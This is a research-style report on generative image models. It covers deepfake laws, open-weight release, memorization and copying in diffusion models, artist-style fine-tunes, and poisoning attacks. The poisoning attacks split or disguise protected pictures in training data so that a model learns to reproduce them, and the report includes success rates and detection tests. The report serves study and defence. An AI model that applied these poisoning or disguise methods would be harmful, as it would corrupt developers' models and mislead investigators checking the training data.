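One of the two main parts of the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported in September that James Strahler had received 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. The Act's maximum for publishing an image is two years if it shows an adult and three if it shows a child, so much of his sentence probably reflects his other crimes. The offence doesn't cover making an image and keeping it private.

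The other part binds online services, and the FTC, a consumer-protection agency, enforces it. Since 19 May 2026, these services have had to give people a way to report such images and remove them, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The rule applies to sites and apps that host users' content or regularly publish intimate images without consent, and a violation can cost up to $53,088, as The Record reported. A model hub that displays users' pictures probably has to comply for those pictures. But the duty concerns photos and videos, so it does not obviously cover a LoRA that can draw a particular person.

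Enforcement against services has mostly consisted of letters. Shortly before the deadline, the FTC reminded 15 large companies, not including Civitai or Hugging Face, of their duties. On 20 May it warned 12 nudify websites, using a letter template that cites potential violations of the removal rules. A nudify site could in principle fix those violations by adding a removal form and continue making pictures. Victims whose requests go unanswered can complain to the FTC, which explains the process in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The Justice Department has also seized websites that published forged nude pictures of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

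Minnesota went further and banned nudification technology itself. In July 2026 xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), a critic of both Grok and the law, argued that xAI has a good free-speech case because the law's wording is so broad. A federal ban on such tools would probably face the same challenge.

### The law in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The offence can apply to someone who trains, shares or merely keeps a LoRA made for this purpose. The words "made or adapted" exclude the developer of a general-purpose model, even if offenders build on that model. Because the offence is so new, it is not yet clear how courts will treat a file with several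 uses.

Since February 2026, a separate offence in England and Wales has covered creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one. Unlike the American offence, it applies even if nobody publishes the picture. Ofcom regulates online services under the Online Safety Act. In November 2025 it fined the operator of a nudify site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, not for the pictures.

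The EU's AI Act requires developers of image generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it as synthetic, and it requires organisations that publish deepfakes to label them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, with a few months' grace for older systems. Open models are not exempt, but people who make pictures for purely personal reasons do not have to label them. The marking rule is also less effective for open models because a user can often remove the code that adds the mark.

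In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to add nudification to the Act's banned practices from 2 December. The ban covers systems offered for making child abuse images or sexual pictures of people without their consent, and systems released without reasonable safeguards against such use. The safeguards requirement could matter a great deal to developers of open models, depending on whether a filter that users can delete counts as reasonable. The rule is only days old, so there is no enforcement record to settle that. A separate directive requires member states to make sharing such pictures a crime by June 2027. The best-known European case so far, the Commission's investigation of X over Grok, is based on the law for online platforms and concerns a hosted tool.

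### Should developers release the weights at all?

People who want to restrict releases can point out that none of the measures described above stops a determined user, and that developers can't recall a released model, as Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed. Their strongest evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, which reported that offenders prefer open models and have trained LoRAs on survivors' images. A hosted service would have had a chance to refuse their requests.

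Defenders of open release reply that openness should be judged by the harm it adds to what people could do anyway. Grok produced huge numbers of sexualised pictures without anyone downloading its weights. Old models are already on many computers, so withholding a new one of similar ability would hinder offenders little, while students, artists and small companies would lose a tool they can run privately and cheaply. A US government review in July 2024 found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights in general. Openness also helps safety research, such as Rando and colleagues' study of the Safety Checker. Outside researchers can test erasure properly only on weights they can retrain.

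The argument about extra harm is convincing for one more image model of familiar quality, but much less so for a model that can do something new. Open video models may be an example, since the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts connect their arrival with the jump in AI abuse videos in 2025. If the analysts are right, the first capable open model of a new kind does far more damage than the tenth, so developers should filter the data, test how the weights behave after retraining and consider a hosted release before that first model is out.

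## When does a model reproduce images it was trained on, and can that be prevented?

A training set with no abusive material can still cause problems, because a model sometimes reproduces the ordinary photographs, product pictures and paintings in it.

### What counts as a copy

A model trained on a photograph of a beige sofa under a framed poster of a cartoon fox could copy or imitate it in several ways. A near-exact copy reproduces the whole photograph, with only small differences like those caused by saving it at lower quality. A template copy keeps the sofa, the wall and the camera angle but puts a different poster in the frame. The model might also draw the fox in a new scene, which copies a recognisable character without matching any one training picture. Or it might imitate the style of the fox's artist, for example in a picture of a lighthouse.

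Studies of memorization mostly count near-exact copies, template copies or both. Carlini, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, counted only near-exact copies. They did not count a perfectly recognisable picture of Barack Obama from Stable Diffusion, because no training photograph was close enough to it. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, used a broader definition that covers any foreground or background object that also appears in a training image. They left out style because they considered it too subjective and not usually an infringement.

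Neither definition covers a known character in a new pose. A low copying rate therefore doesn't address the concerns of an illustrator whose style a model imitates, or of a studio whose character it reproduces in new scenes.

### How often early models copied

Somepalli and colleagues picked 9,000 random images from a set of 12 million used in the last rounds of training Stable Diffusion 1.4. They had the model generate one picture from each image's caption, then searched the 12 million images for matches. The search used SSCD, a network built to recognise copies even after editing. It scores the similarity of two pictures as 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

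About 170 of the 9,000 generated pictures, or 1.9 percent, scored above 0.5, where copying was common. None matched the image whose caption had prompted it, so the copies were of other training images. The search covered 12 million images, less than 0.6 percent of the training data, so it must have missed copies of the rest.

Nasr and colleagues looked where they expected to find the most copies. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, about 0.2 percent of the 160 million in their count, and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in all. Different random starting points should give different pictures, so they treated a caption as suspicious if at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. They then measured the distance between each suspicious picture $a$ and a training image $b$:

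$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of colour values in a picture, each between 0 and 1. If every value differs by 0.1, the distance is 0.1. A distance of up to 0.15 counted as a copy, and 94 images met this threshold. Adding near copies that people identified by eye brought the total to 109. Most (58 percent) were photographs of a recognisable person, and 35 percent carried an explicit and restrictive copyright notice.

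That is about one caption in 3,200, but the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because people seldom type the caption of a heavily duplicated image. The same model reproduced none of the 10,000 most unusual images in its training set. Dividing 109 by 175 million would also be misleading, because the method flagged a picture only if the model produced it repeatedly.

The choice of images also complicates the same paper's comparison of Stable Diffusion with Imagen, a closed model from Google. Imagen reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images, which Nasr and colleagues call a significantly higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. But those 1,000 images are a more extreme selection than the 350,000 most duplicated images used to test Stable Diffusion. Better evidence that Imagen memorized more is that it reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual training images, each of which appeared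 only once in the data.

*Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gives the closest estimate of how often copying occurs in ordinary use. It compared 100,000 pictures, which Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated from real users' prompts, with about 400 million training images. About 1,200 pictures, or 1.2 percent, had a similarity score above 0.5. Some of these were false alarms caused by plain textures, but the search covered only 40 percent of the training images and so missed other copies. About 1 percent is a reasonable rough figure for copying in this broad sense, but only for that model.

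### Newer models and newer measurements

No comparable rate seems to exist for SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX. Kim and No (2026) wrote in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that nobody had yet systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 because most earlier studies had.

In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney 6.1 with phrases that had made Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy. All three reproduced some template images, though less than the older models did and sometimes only in part. When asked for a beach towel, for example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced the whole template but still drew a person in the same pose. These results are examples rather than rates, so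 they show only that newer models still copy sometimes.

Older evidence suggests that the kind of copying changed between model generations. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that memorized pictures are already sharp after a single denoising step, while others are still blurry, so finding them took much less computation. The table shows the number of copies from each model. Webster tested every model except the two Stable Diffusion versions by reusing prompts already known to cause copying, so the counts for these other models would miss pictures that only they had memorized.

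| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Near-exact copies | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | no | 71 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | yes | 4 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | yes | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | unknown | 2 | 8 |
| RealisticVision (from Stable Diffusion 1) | no | 90 | 32 |

Near-exact copies nearly disappeared in Stable Diffusion 2 (four remained, or zero according to the paper's text), while almost half of the template copies remained. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) studies only template copying in Stable Diffusion 2, because near-exact copying is much rarer in models trained on deduplicated data.

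These counts all depend on a similarity threshold, and a picture generated from a caption will resemble the captioned image even if the model has never memorized it. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) took 2,365 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had not memorized and checked whether pictures generated from each image's caption resembled it more than they resembled random images. This test wrongly classified 596 of the 2,365 as copied.

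They then generated 12 pictures for each of 300 captions whose images the model had not memorized, and measured how similar the pictures were to the caption's own image. They counted a suspected image as copied only if its median similarity was exceptionally high compared with this baseline. The test confirmed 36 of 61 images that other researchers had already identified as copied, with an expected error rate of at most 5 percent. Using the highest similarity instead of the median raised this to about 46, because it also caught images that the model copies only occasionally. Only 39 of the 1,826 pictures generated from the suspect prompts matched a training image pixel by pixel. In most other cases, the model had copied the layout.

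Memorized images also survive in models that hobbyists build. In RealisticVision 5.1, a community fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the test confirmed 30 of the 61 images, including 29 that it had also confirmed in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Memorized images can therefore keep circulating as long as people build on the old models.

### Duplicates and specific captions

Each duplicate of an image gives the model another chance to learn it. In the 2022 study by Somepalli and colleagues, training images that the model copied closely had 34 duplicates on average, compared with about 12 for randomly chosen training images.

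A small training set has a similar effect, because the model sees each image more often. Majhi and Bagchi trained small models from scratch and generated 500 pictures with each. The model trained on 200 images produced 401 copies, and the one trained on 500 produced 103. The model trained on 1,000 images produced two, but training it three times as long raised the number to 24. Fine-tuning a model on a few dozen pictures is at the risky end of this range, and some people do it because they want copies. According to *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier work found that memorization also grows with the rank of a LoRA, which is the 8 in a LoRA made of a 1,000 by 8 and an 8 by 1,000 table.

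In a 2023 study, Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied duplicated training images only when the captions of the duplicates were also alike. They tested this by prompting the model with those captions. Webster similarly found that the images the model copied exactly tended to be duplicated in both picture and text.

A model is more likely to reproduce a training image if the caption is specific to that image. Somepalli and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the same pictures with different kinds of captions. The model copied least when every picture had the caption "An image" and most when each had its own description. Captions made of random words fell in between, which suggests that a caption leads to more copying when it also describes the picture. When the researchers duplicated images but gave each duplicate a different caption, copying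 went down as the number of duplicates rose.

### How guidance strengthens a memorized image

Classifier-free guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. It uses the same pair of noise estimates as the erasure method ESD, one with the prompt and one without. In each denoising round, the program multiplies the difference between them by a guidance scale $g$, often 7.5, and adds the result to the estimate without the prompt:

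$$\epsilon_g=\epsilon_\varnothing+g\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the noise estimate with the prompt and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the estimate without it. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains how this formula can reproduce a training image. Each noise estimate implies a prediction of the finished latent, and guidance combines these predictions the same way it combines the estimates.

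Take one number in the latent, and suppose it is 0.3 in the memorized image. In the first round the denoiser sees only noise. Without a prompt, it can do little better than predict the average over all training images, say 0.1. With the memorized prompt, it already predicts 0.3. Guidance then gives

$$0.1+7.5\times(0.3-0.1)=1.6$$

This far overshoots the training image, but the scheduler moves only part of the way towards it in one round. The unfinished picture now contains traces of the memorized image. In the next round, the estimate without the prompt starts from that picture, so it also moves towards 0.3. If both predictions have reached 0.3 by the last round, their difference is zero and the result is $0.3+7.5\times 0=0.3$, as in the training image.

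The proofs assume an ideal denoiser, but measurements on a real one fit them quite well. Kim and colleagues generated 20 pictures for each of 446 prompts that Webster had collected as likely to cause copying. With a strict similarity threshold of 0.7, 135 of the prompts produced a copy at least once. For those prompts, the model's predictions were closer to the training image from the first round onwards. (That 311 known suspects produced no copy in 20 attempts is another sign of how much the threshold matters.)

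### Why short prompts are risky

Kim and No traced memorization partly to how Stable Diffusion 1.4 handles short prompts. Its text encoder always returns 77 lists of numbers, one per token. The prompt's words are followed by an end marker, which summarises the whole prompt, and the encoder fills the remaining places with repeats of that marker. With a short prompt, the denoiser therefore receives a few lists for the words and dozens of nearly identical summaries. All the memorized prompts reported in earlier studies were under 40 tokens long.

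They removed different parts of the encoder's output and compared the new picture with the original copy. Removing the end marker itself changed almost nothing, leaving a similarity of 0.95. Removing the lists for the prompt's own words gave a similarity of 0.42, and removing the repeats of the end marker produced an entirely different picture, with a similarity of 0.07.

They conclude that the repeats, rather than duplicated training images, mainly explain why near-exact copying almost vanished in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which fills the empty places in a prompt with a different token. The experiments are good evidence that the repeats strengthen copying, but the conclusion goes too far because version 2.1 changed both the encoder and the training data. Separating the effects would require retraining a model with only one of those changes. Few short prompts produce a copy even though all of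 them contain the repeats, so something must first have linked the prompt to one image.

Templates are a separate problem, and many come from online shops. A print-on-demand shop puts thousands of designs on the same photograph of a T-shirt, a rug or a phone case. Duplicate-detection software often misses these pictures because the designs differ, but the model is still trained repeatedly on the same room or person, each time with the same product phrase in the caption.

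Yarkoni and colleagues collected 108 such phrases from shop websites, added simple descriptions such as "floral" or "blue", and generated 11,400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They identified 67 copied templates, and 43 of the phrases produced at least one. A request for a blue unisex T-shirt could return the face of a real person who had modelled for a shop. Earlier studies had usually obtained real faces by prompting with a person's name. Some pictures combined several sources, such as a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another, which makes it hard to tell which image the model copied.

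People occasionally type these phrases, which appear in 818 of 1.8 million prompts in a Stable Diffusion collection and 12,706 of 7.1 million in a Midjourney one. Yarkoni and colleagues ran 35 of the shortest prompts containing them through Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 15 produced a known template. Short prompts are the most likely to do this, so the rate for all prompts with these phrases is probably lower.

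### Changing what the model learns from

The simplest defence is to remove duplicates before training. Nasr and colleagues tested this on a small model by removing 5,275 near duplicates from a set of 50,000 tiny pictures. In about a million attempts, the model reproduced 986 training images, down 23 percent from 1,280. They expect a larger effect in models like Stable Diffusion, where duplication and copying are more closely related. Webster's counts are consistent with this, though the changed encoder may be partly responsible. To catch templates, a developer would need to search for pictures that match only in part.

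Removing duplicate training images probably does little harm to image quality. Somepalli and colleagues found in 2023 that light duplication made no difference to FID, a standard measure of how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, and that heavy duplication made it worse.

Developers can also change the captions to reduce copying. In *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), training with more general captions lowered a replication score from 0.662 to 0.449. The FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, barely changed, from 17.39 to 17.41. A second technique in the paper lowered the replication score to 0.257 at one strong setting, but the FID rose to about 62, a severe loss of quality. When there were many duplicates, giving each its own caption, as Somepalli and colleagues did, reduced copying but moderately worsened the FID.

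In principle, training with differential privacy is stronger than either approach. It caps how much each image can affect the weights and adds noise. Nasr and colleagues tried it on small diffusion models, and training failed every time, even with weak privacy settings.

Someone who downloads a model can't switch off a defence built into its weights, but they can cause new copying by fine-tuning it. When Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 captioned web images without added duplicates, the model became much more likely to reproduce training images.

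### Changing how the model generates

Other defences work during generation and do not change the model's weights. Some add random words or numbers to the prompt. Wen and colleagues adjust the encoded prompt so that the model's noise estimates with and without it differ less, which gives guidance a smaller difference to amplify. Ren and colleagues change how cross-attention distributes attention among the tokens. Kim and No replace the repeated end markers with a neutral token and hide the original marker.

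The table combines two tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Majhi and Bagchi used the median test to count how many of their 61 images the model still typically copied, and the 0.5 threshold to count how many it copied at least once. Kim and No used 458 prompts that reliably cause copying and measured the average similarity between the protected and unprotected pictures.

| Defence | Typically copied, of 61 | Copied at least once, of 61 | Similarity to unprotected picture |
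|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 | 1 by definition |
| Random words | 11 | 22 | 0.58 |
| Random numbers | 10 | 22 | 0.53 |
| Wen and colleagues | 0 | 21 | 0.51 |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 | 17 | 0.09 |
| Kim and No | – | – | 0.08 |

With the method by Wen and colleagues, the model typically copied no images, but 21 images still appeared at least once among the pictures generated from their prompts. A stronger setting reduced that to nine. Kim and No's prompts were also harder, because they had mostly kept those that copied the same image in all ten attempts. The defence makes a copy much less likely in any one picture, but a user who makes hundreds will probably still get one.

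Kim and No's method had little effect on 1,500 ordinary prompts, lowering a score for how well pictures match prompts from 0.35 to 0.34. They criticise Ren and colleagues' method for distorting pictures, although the two methods have nearly the same automatic quality scores.

In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) spread attention across neighbouring tokens, then strengthen the prompt's own words and weaken the padding. This reduced average similarity to the training image from 0.55 to 0.21, but it also lowered the prompt-match score from 0.30 to 0.27, along with a score that predicts which pictures people prefer. On DeepFloyd IF, their method cut template copies from 56 to 29 of 144 pictures, again with some loss of quality.

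They also checked whether turning guidance down would be enough. Reducing its strength by as much as their method does, without changing its direction, lowered the similarity only from 0.55 to 0.50. Jain and colleagues instead start without the prompt and turn guidance on later. Kim, Kim and Lee say this avoids the early push that starts the copying.

An operator can limit the loss of image quality by intervening only when a detector flags a prompt. Joo and colleagues tried this with a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary prompts. The average effect on ordinary pictures was tiny, but for memorized prompts, similarity to the training images fell only to 0.35 because the detector missed some of those prompts.

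Templates are harder to suppress. Yarkoni and colleagues tested an existing defence on the 43 phrases that had produced templates, trying each phrase three times. Without the defence, 28 phrases produced templates again, compared with 22 when it was used. Some of the pictures made with the defence no longer showed the requested product. The defence rewords the prompt, which helps little when a short product phrase triggers the copying and stays in every version.

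Anyone who runs an open model can leave these methods out, but users who might otherwise copy a training image by accident have good reason to use them.

### Removing neurons and checking finished pictures

Hintersdorf and colleagues looked for where the network stores memorized images, and found individual neurons in the cross-attention layers that trigger copying. They then deactivated those neurons. According to Kim, Kim and Lee, this works by weakening the prediction that guidance would otherwise amplify. A developer could release a model with those neurons removed, and users could not simply switch them back on. But users could download an older copy, and fine-tuning might undo the removal, as it sometimes restores erased concepts.

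It is also unclear whether a few neurons hold each image. Kim and No cite a 2025 paper by Kowalczuk and colleagues titled *Finding Dori: Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Is Not Local*. That group includes all five researchers who had found the neurons. Either way, removing neurons one image at a time would work poorly for templates, because many phrases can produce the same template and one phrase can produce several.

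The last option is to compare each finished picture with the training images and withhold any that are too close. This doesn't change the pictures that pass, so the only drawback for quality is false alarms. With the usual threshold of 0.5, false alarms seem to be rare on ordinary photographs. Majhi and Bagchi found one among 2,365 pictures made from captions of images that the model had not memorized. Somepalli and colleagues noticed that plain textures cause more.

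Missed copies are the larger problem. A similarity score for the whole picture can miss a copied sofa in the background or a copied tattoo on a new body. Detectors that monitor the generation process instead of comparing pictures don't reliably solve this. Yarkoni and colleagues tried one on templates, and it caught 72 percent of the copies, but only 52 percent of the pictures it flagged were copies.

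Checking whether a generated picture copies a training image requires the training images, or at least a fingerprint of each one. If the developer keeps the data private, people who download the model have neither. A hosted service can check every picture before returning it. With an open model, the developer would have to publish the fingerprints along with the weights, and each user could still delete the check.

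## How do people make a model copy protected work on purpose?

Someone who wants a model to copy a particular artist or character can fine-tune an open model on pictures of their choice, often for a few dollars, instead of relying on what it has already memorized. Model hubs host many of these fine-tuned models. Wang, Xu and Lin counted 9,065 shared models that advertise protected material, and *What Lurks Within?* (2025) lists "game" and "cartoon" among the most frequent tags on Civitai.

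### What a model can learn from a few pictures

Textual inversion, the lightest method, leaves the model's weights alone and adds one new word to its vocabulary. The text encoder normally begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token in the prompt. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, invented a word and searched for the numbers that would make the model draw a particular object or style, using only three to five pictures of it. The search minimises the same error as the model's original training:

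$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y_v)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $v$ is the list of numbers that represents the new word, and $y_v$ is a neutral caption that contains it, such as "a photo of" followed by the word. As before, the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise $\epsilon$ in an unfinished picture $z_t$, using the encoded caption as a guide. Only $v$ changes during the search.

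Because the weights stay the same, the new word can only refer to something the model can already draw, but it can be more precise than a description. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe each object in up to 30 words, and the pictures made from those captions lost details that the new word preserved, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. The pictures made with the new word were variations on the object rather than exact copies.

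A LoRA changes how the denoiser draws, so it can add a face or a kind of brushwork that the base model handles badly. The LoRA file then contains information about the style, and *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) proposes studying artists' styles by comparing LoRAs instead of pictures. DreamBooth, a technique Google announced in August 2022, fine-tunes the model itself on as few as three to five pictures. Google kept its code private because it could be misused, but an engineer at Amazon's cloud division published a version for Stable Diffusion 11 days later.

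It is hard to say how closely these models imitate a style. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (2026) tests LoRAs for individual artists on FLUX.1 and shows examples from Japanese woodblock prints to Russian landscapes. The paper presents these as illustrations rather than measurements, because no one compared the pictures blind. It also finds problems with a common automatic style-similarity score, so a high score alone is weak evidence of a good imitation.

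### What artists, model makers and hubs said

In autumn 2022, the Los Angeles illustrator Hollie Mengert learned from friends and fans that someone had made a model to imitate her style. Baio (2022) interviewed both her and the model's maker, Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, for *Invasive Diffusion*. Kalu had trained the model on 32 of her illustrations with DreamBooth, and the training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. Users typed her name to get her style.

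Mengert told Baio that "it felt invasive that my name was on this tool". She thought the model had picked up her colours and brush textures but not the characters she is proud of. She couldn't have given permission for all the pictures, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House own some of them. Copyright protects the pictures that someone copies to train a model on a style, though it doesn't generally protect the style itself.

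Kalu thought the training was legal and that courts would probably rule it fair use, an American exception to copyright. But he conceded that a model like this "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". After hearing how Mengert felt, he took her name off the model and added a note that she was not involved. Two days later he released another model, trained on 40 pictures by the comic-book artist James Daly III.

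A few days after the South Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi died, a former game developer known as 5you trained a model on his drawings, taken from Google Images without permission. 5you called the model a homage. Many artists called it theft, and 5you reported receiving death threats, according to Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan’s anime community* (2022).

Fine-tuning can also restore a style that a base model has lost. The Polish fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski's name was among the most popular in prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but had much less effect in a later version. Futurism reported that a Civitai user therefore trained a Rutkowski LoRA, describing it as imperfect but "close enough".

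Hugging Face has not always required the same thing before removing a model. The Hugging Face page for *sam-yang*, a textual-inversion model of the illustrator Sam Yang's style, now shows only a notice that access is disabled because the artist explicitly refused consent. When someone reported a different model of Yang's style in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the same site, another user replied that "styles are not copyrighted".

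In *Copyright infringement*, another artist, Bwant, accused a user of training a model on their art as part of a harassment campaign. Hugging Face's staff invited the user to respond and asked Bwant for a formal takedown notice under US copyright law if the two could not settle the dispute. The user offered to remove the model if it infringed copyright. A formal notice helps an artist who can point to copied pictures, but it helps less when the complaint is about style or harassment.

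Rights holders have a stronger position with characters than with styles. In a Shanghai case, a user used a platform to train a LoRA on about twenty screenshots of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and published it there. Others could then generate similar pictures by typing a prompt. In November 2025 the court ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan, about $7,000, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). The court did not hold the platform liable. After receiving the complaint, the platform had removed its Medusa models and updated its keyword filter.

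Another Chinese platform lost a similar case over the superhero Ultraman. According to the law firm CMS, the platform argued that it offered a neutral tool, that users had uploaded the pictures themselves, and that it removed infringing material on request. But China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* describes a section for "IP Works" on the platform's homepage that displayed AI-generated pictures. In December 2024, an appeal court held the platform partly responsible for its users' infringement and upheld an award of 30,000 yuan.

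### Splitting a picture across the training set

In all these cases, the copied pictures were in the training set, where an investigator could find them. Two studies presented in 2024 showed that a model can learn to reproduce a protected picture from a training set that doesn't visibly contain it.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, considered an attacker who owns the copyright to a picture and wants a developer's model to copy it so that they can sue. Their program divided the picture into about five recognisable parts and placed each part in several new pictures, with captions that described the part accurately. One training picture might show a cartoon creature's wings on a different animal, and another might show its hat on a table. After fine-tuning on these pictures, the model put the parts back together when a prompt mentioned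 all of them.

No single training picture looked much like the target. On the SSCD copy-detection score, even the closest picture averaged about 0.44, below the usual threshold of 0.5. In the Pokémon set used for some tests, the ordinary pictures were slightly closer to the target, at 0.49, because the creatures resemble one another.

The researchers repeated the attack on 20 Pokémon targets and 20 targets from a collection of Midjourney pictures, and generated 100 pictures per target with the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4. When one training picture in ten was poisoned, 33 percent of the pictures generated for the Pokémon targets copied the target, as did 48 percent of those for the Midjourney targets. The researchers then added more ordinary training pictures while keeping the number of poisoned ones at about 118 per Midjourney target.

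| Poisoned share | Ordinary pictures | Results that copied the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 5,000 | 25.2% |
| 1.2% | 10,000 | 15.7% |
| 0.4% | 30,000 | 4.6% |
| 0.2% | 60,000 | 1.1% |

With a training set of 60,000 pictures, the model copied the target about once in 90 attempts. That rate is too low for someone who wants copies on demand, but the plaintiff in this scenario needs only one. The attack stopped working when only six of the poisoned pictures made it into a training set of 10,000.

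A large developer is probably in less danger than these rates suggest. In the main tests on version 1.4, the first copy appeared after an average of 32 to 61 passes through the training set, depending on the target and the poisoned share. Developers training on hundreds of millions of pictures rarely make that many passes. The attack also needs a target that divides cleanly into parts. Finally, a similarity score above 0.5 does not legally establish infringement.

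The title's claim about stronger models rests on five versions of Stable Diffusion 1. Copying of the Pokémon rose from 8.6 percent in version 1.1 to 32.9 percent in version 1.4, then fell to 31.4 percent in version 1.5. These versions differ mainly in how much they were trained, so the results provide little evidence about SDXL or FLUX.

### Hiding a picture inside a different one

In *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) hid a whole picture instead of its parts. An autoencoder compresses each training picture into a latent before the denoiser learns from it. Two pictures can look different and still have very similar latents, so the researchers altered harmless-looking pictures until their latents nearly matched those of the pictures they wanted to copy. A model trained on the disguised pictures learned the content of the hidden ones.

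Researchers used stand-ins for protected work, including paintings by Van Gogh. Textual inversion recovered a letter "A" hidden in photographs of a water bottle, *The Sunflowers* from sketches of houses, and the style of *The Starry Night* from watercolours. DreamBooth could also recover hidden subjects.

These tests used only disguised pictures for training. For a harder test, the team mixed 1,000 ordinary portraits with 100 disguised ones (five pictures, each repeated 20 times). Three of the 20 portraits the trained model generated showed the hidden letter.

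Complicated pictures were harder to hide than a letter. The house sketches worked only over a blurred version of the painting, which kept its colours, and failed on a white background. The routine training step of flipping pictures left to right also interfered with the more complicated disguises, although the researchers could make them more resistant. They did not establish how many disguised pictures an attacker would need in a web-sized training set.

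The method matters because a copyright claim in the United States usually requires proof that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Searching the training set is an obvious way to prove access. Artists suing Stability AI, for example, relied on a search tool that found their work in LAION-5B. A search by eye would miss a disguised picture, and the developer could point to a dataset that appears to contain none of the plaintiff's work.

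Lu and colleagues propose a broader test, called acknowledgment, under which a training picture would count as drawing on a protected work if the two had similar latents, whatever the picture looked like. The test is a suggestion to courts and regulators, not existing law. It may be less necessary than it seems, because American courts can sometimes infer access when two works are too alike for coincidence. Whoever made the disguised picture must also have had the original, and their files or messages might show that. The harder case is a developer who unknowingly collects someone else's disguised pictures from the web.

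### Testing for disguised pictures

The same autoencoder can reveal disguised pictures. In the test that Lu and colleagues propose, an investigator first computes the latent of the protected work and looks for training pictures with similar latents. The investigator then compresses and expands each suspect. An ordinary picture stays much the same, but a disguised one comes out looking like the work hidden in it.

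With the protected work available for comparison, the first step alone found every disguise in their tests and raised no false alarms. Without it, an investigator can still measure how much each picture changes when the autoencoder compresses and expands it:

$$d\big(\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x)),\, x\big) \ge \zeta$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the picture $x$, $\mathcal{D}$ expands it again, and $d$ measures the visible difference between the original and the result. The test flags the picture if the difference reaches the threshold $\zeta$. Out of 100 ordinary photographs, this version wrongly flagged none when used to detect hidden styles and two when used to detect hidden paintings. It wrongly flagged 42 when used to detect the hidden letter, because adding one letter changes a picture so little that the test measures about the same difference for a disguised picture as for an ordinary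 one.

Even the good results are preliminary, because they come from about ten disguised pictures and the researchers set each threshold using the same pictures they then tested. An investigator also needs the right encoder and the training set, which many developers keep private. Lu and colleagues tried to build a disguise that would pass the second step, but the model no longer learned the hidden letter from it. They did not test for works split across several pictures, and a search for latents similar to the whole work would probably miss the pieces used by Wang, Shen and colleagues.

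### How Glaze and Nightshade mislead training

Artists can also exploit the difference between what people see and what an encoder computes. Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to an artwork before the artist posts it, so that a model fine-tuned on the altered image learns the wrong style.

Glaze first makes a copy of the artwork in a very different style, such as a Van Gogh version of a cartoon. It then looks for a barely visible change to the original, called a cloak, that makes the encoder treat it like the copy. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, write this as

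$$\min_{\delta}\; \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\, \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < p$$

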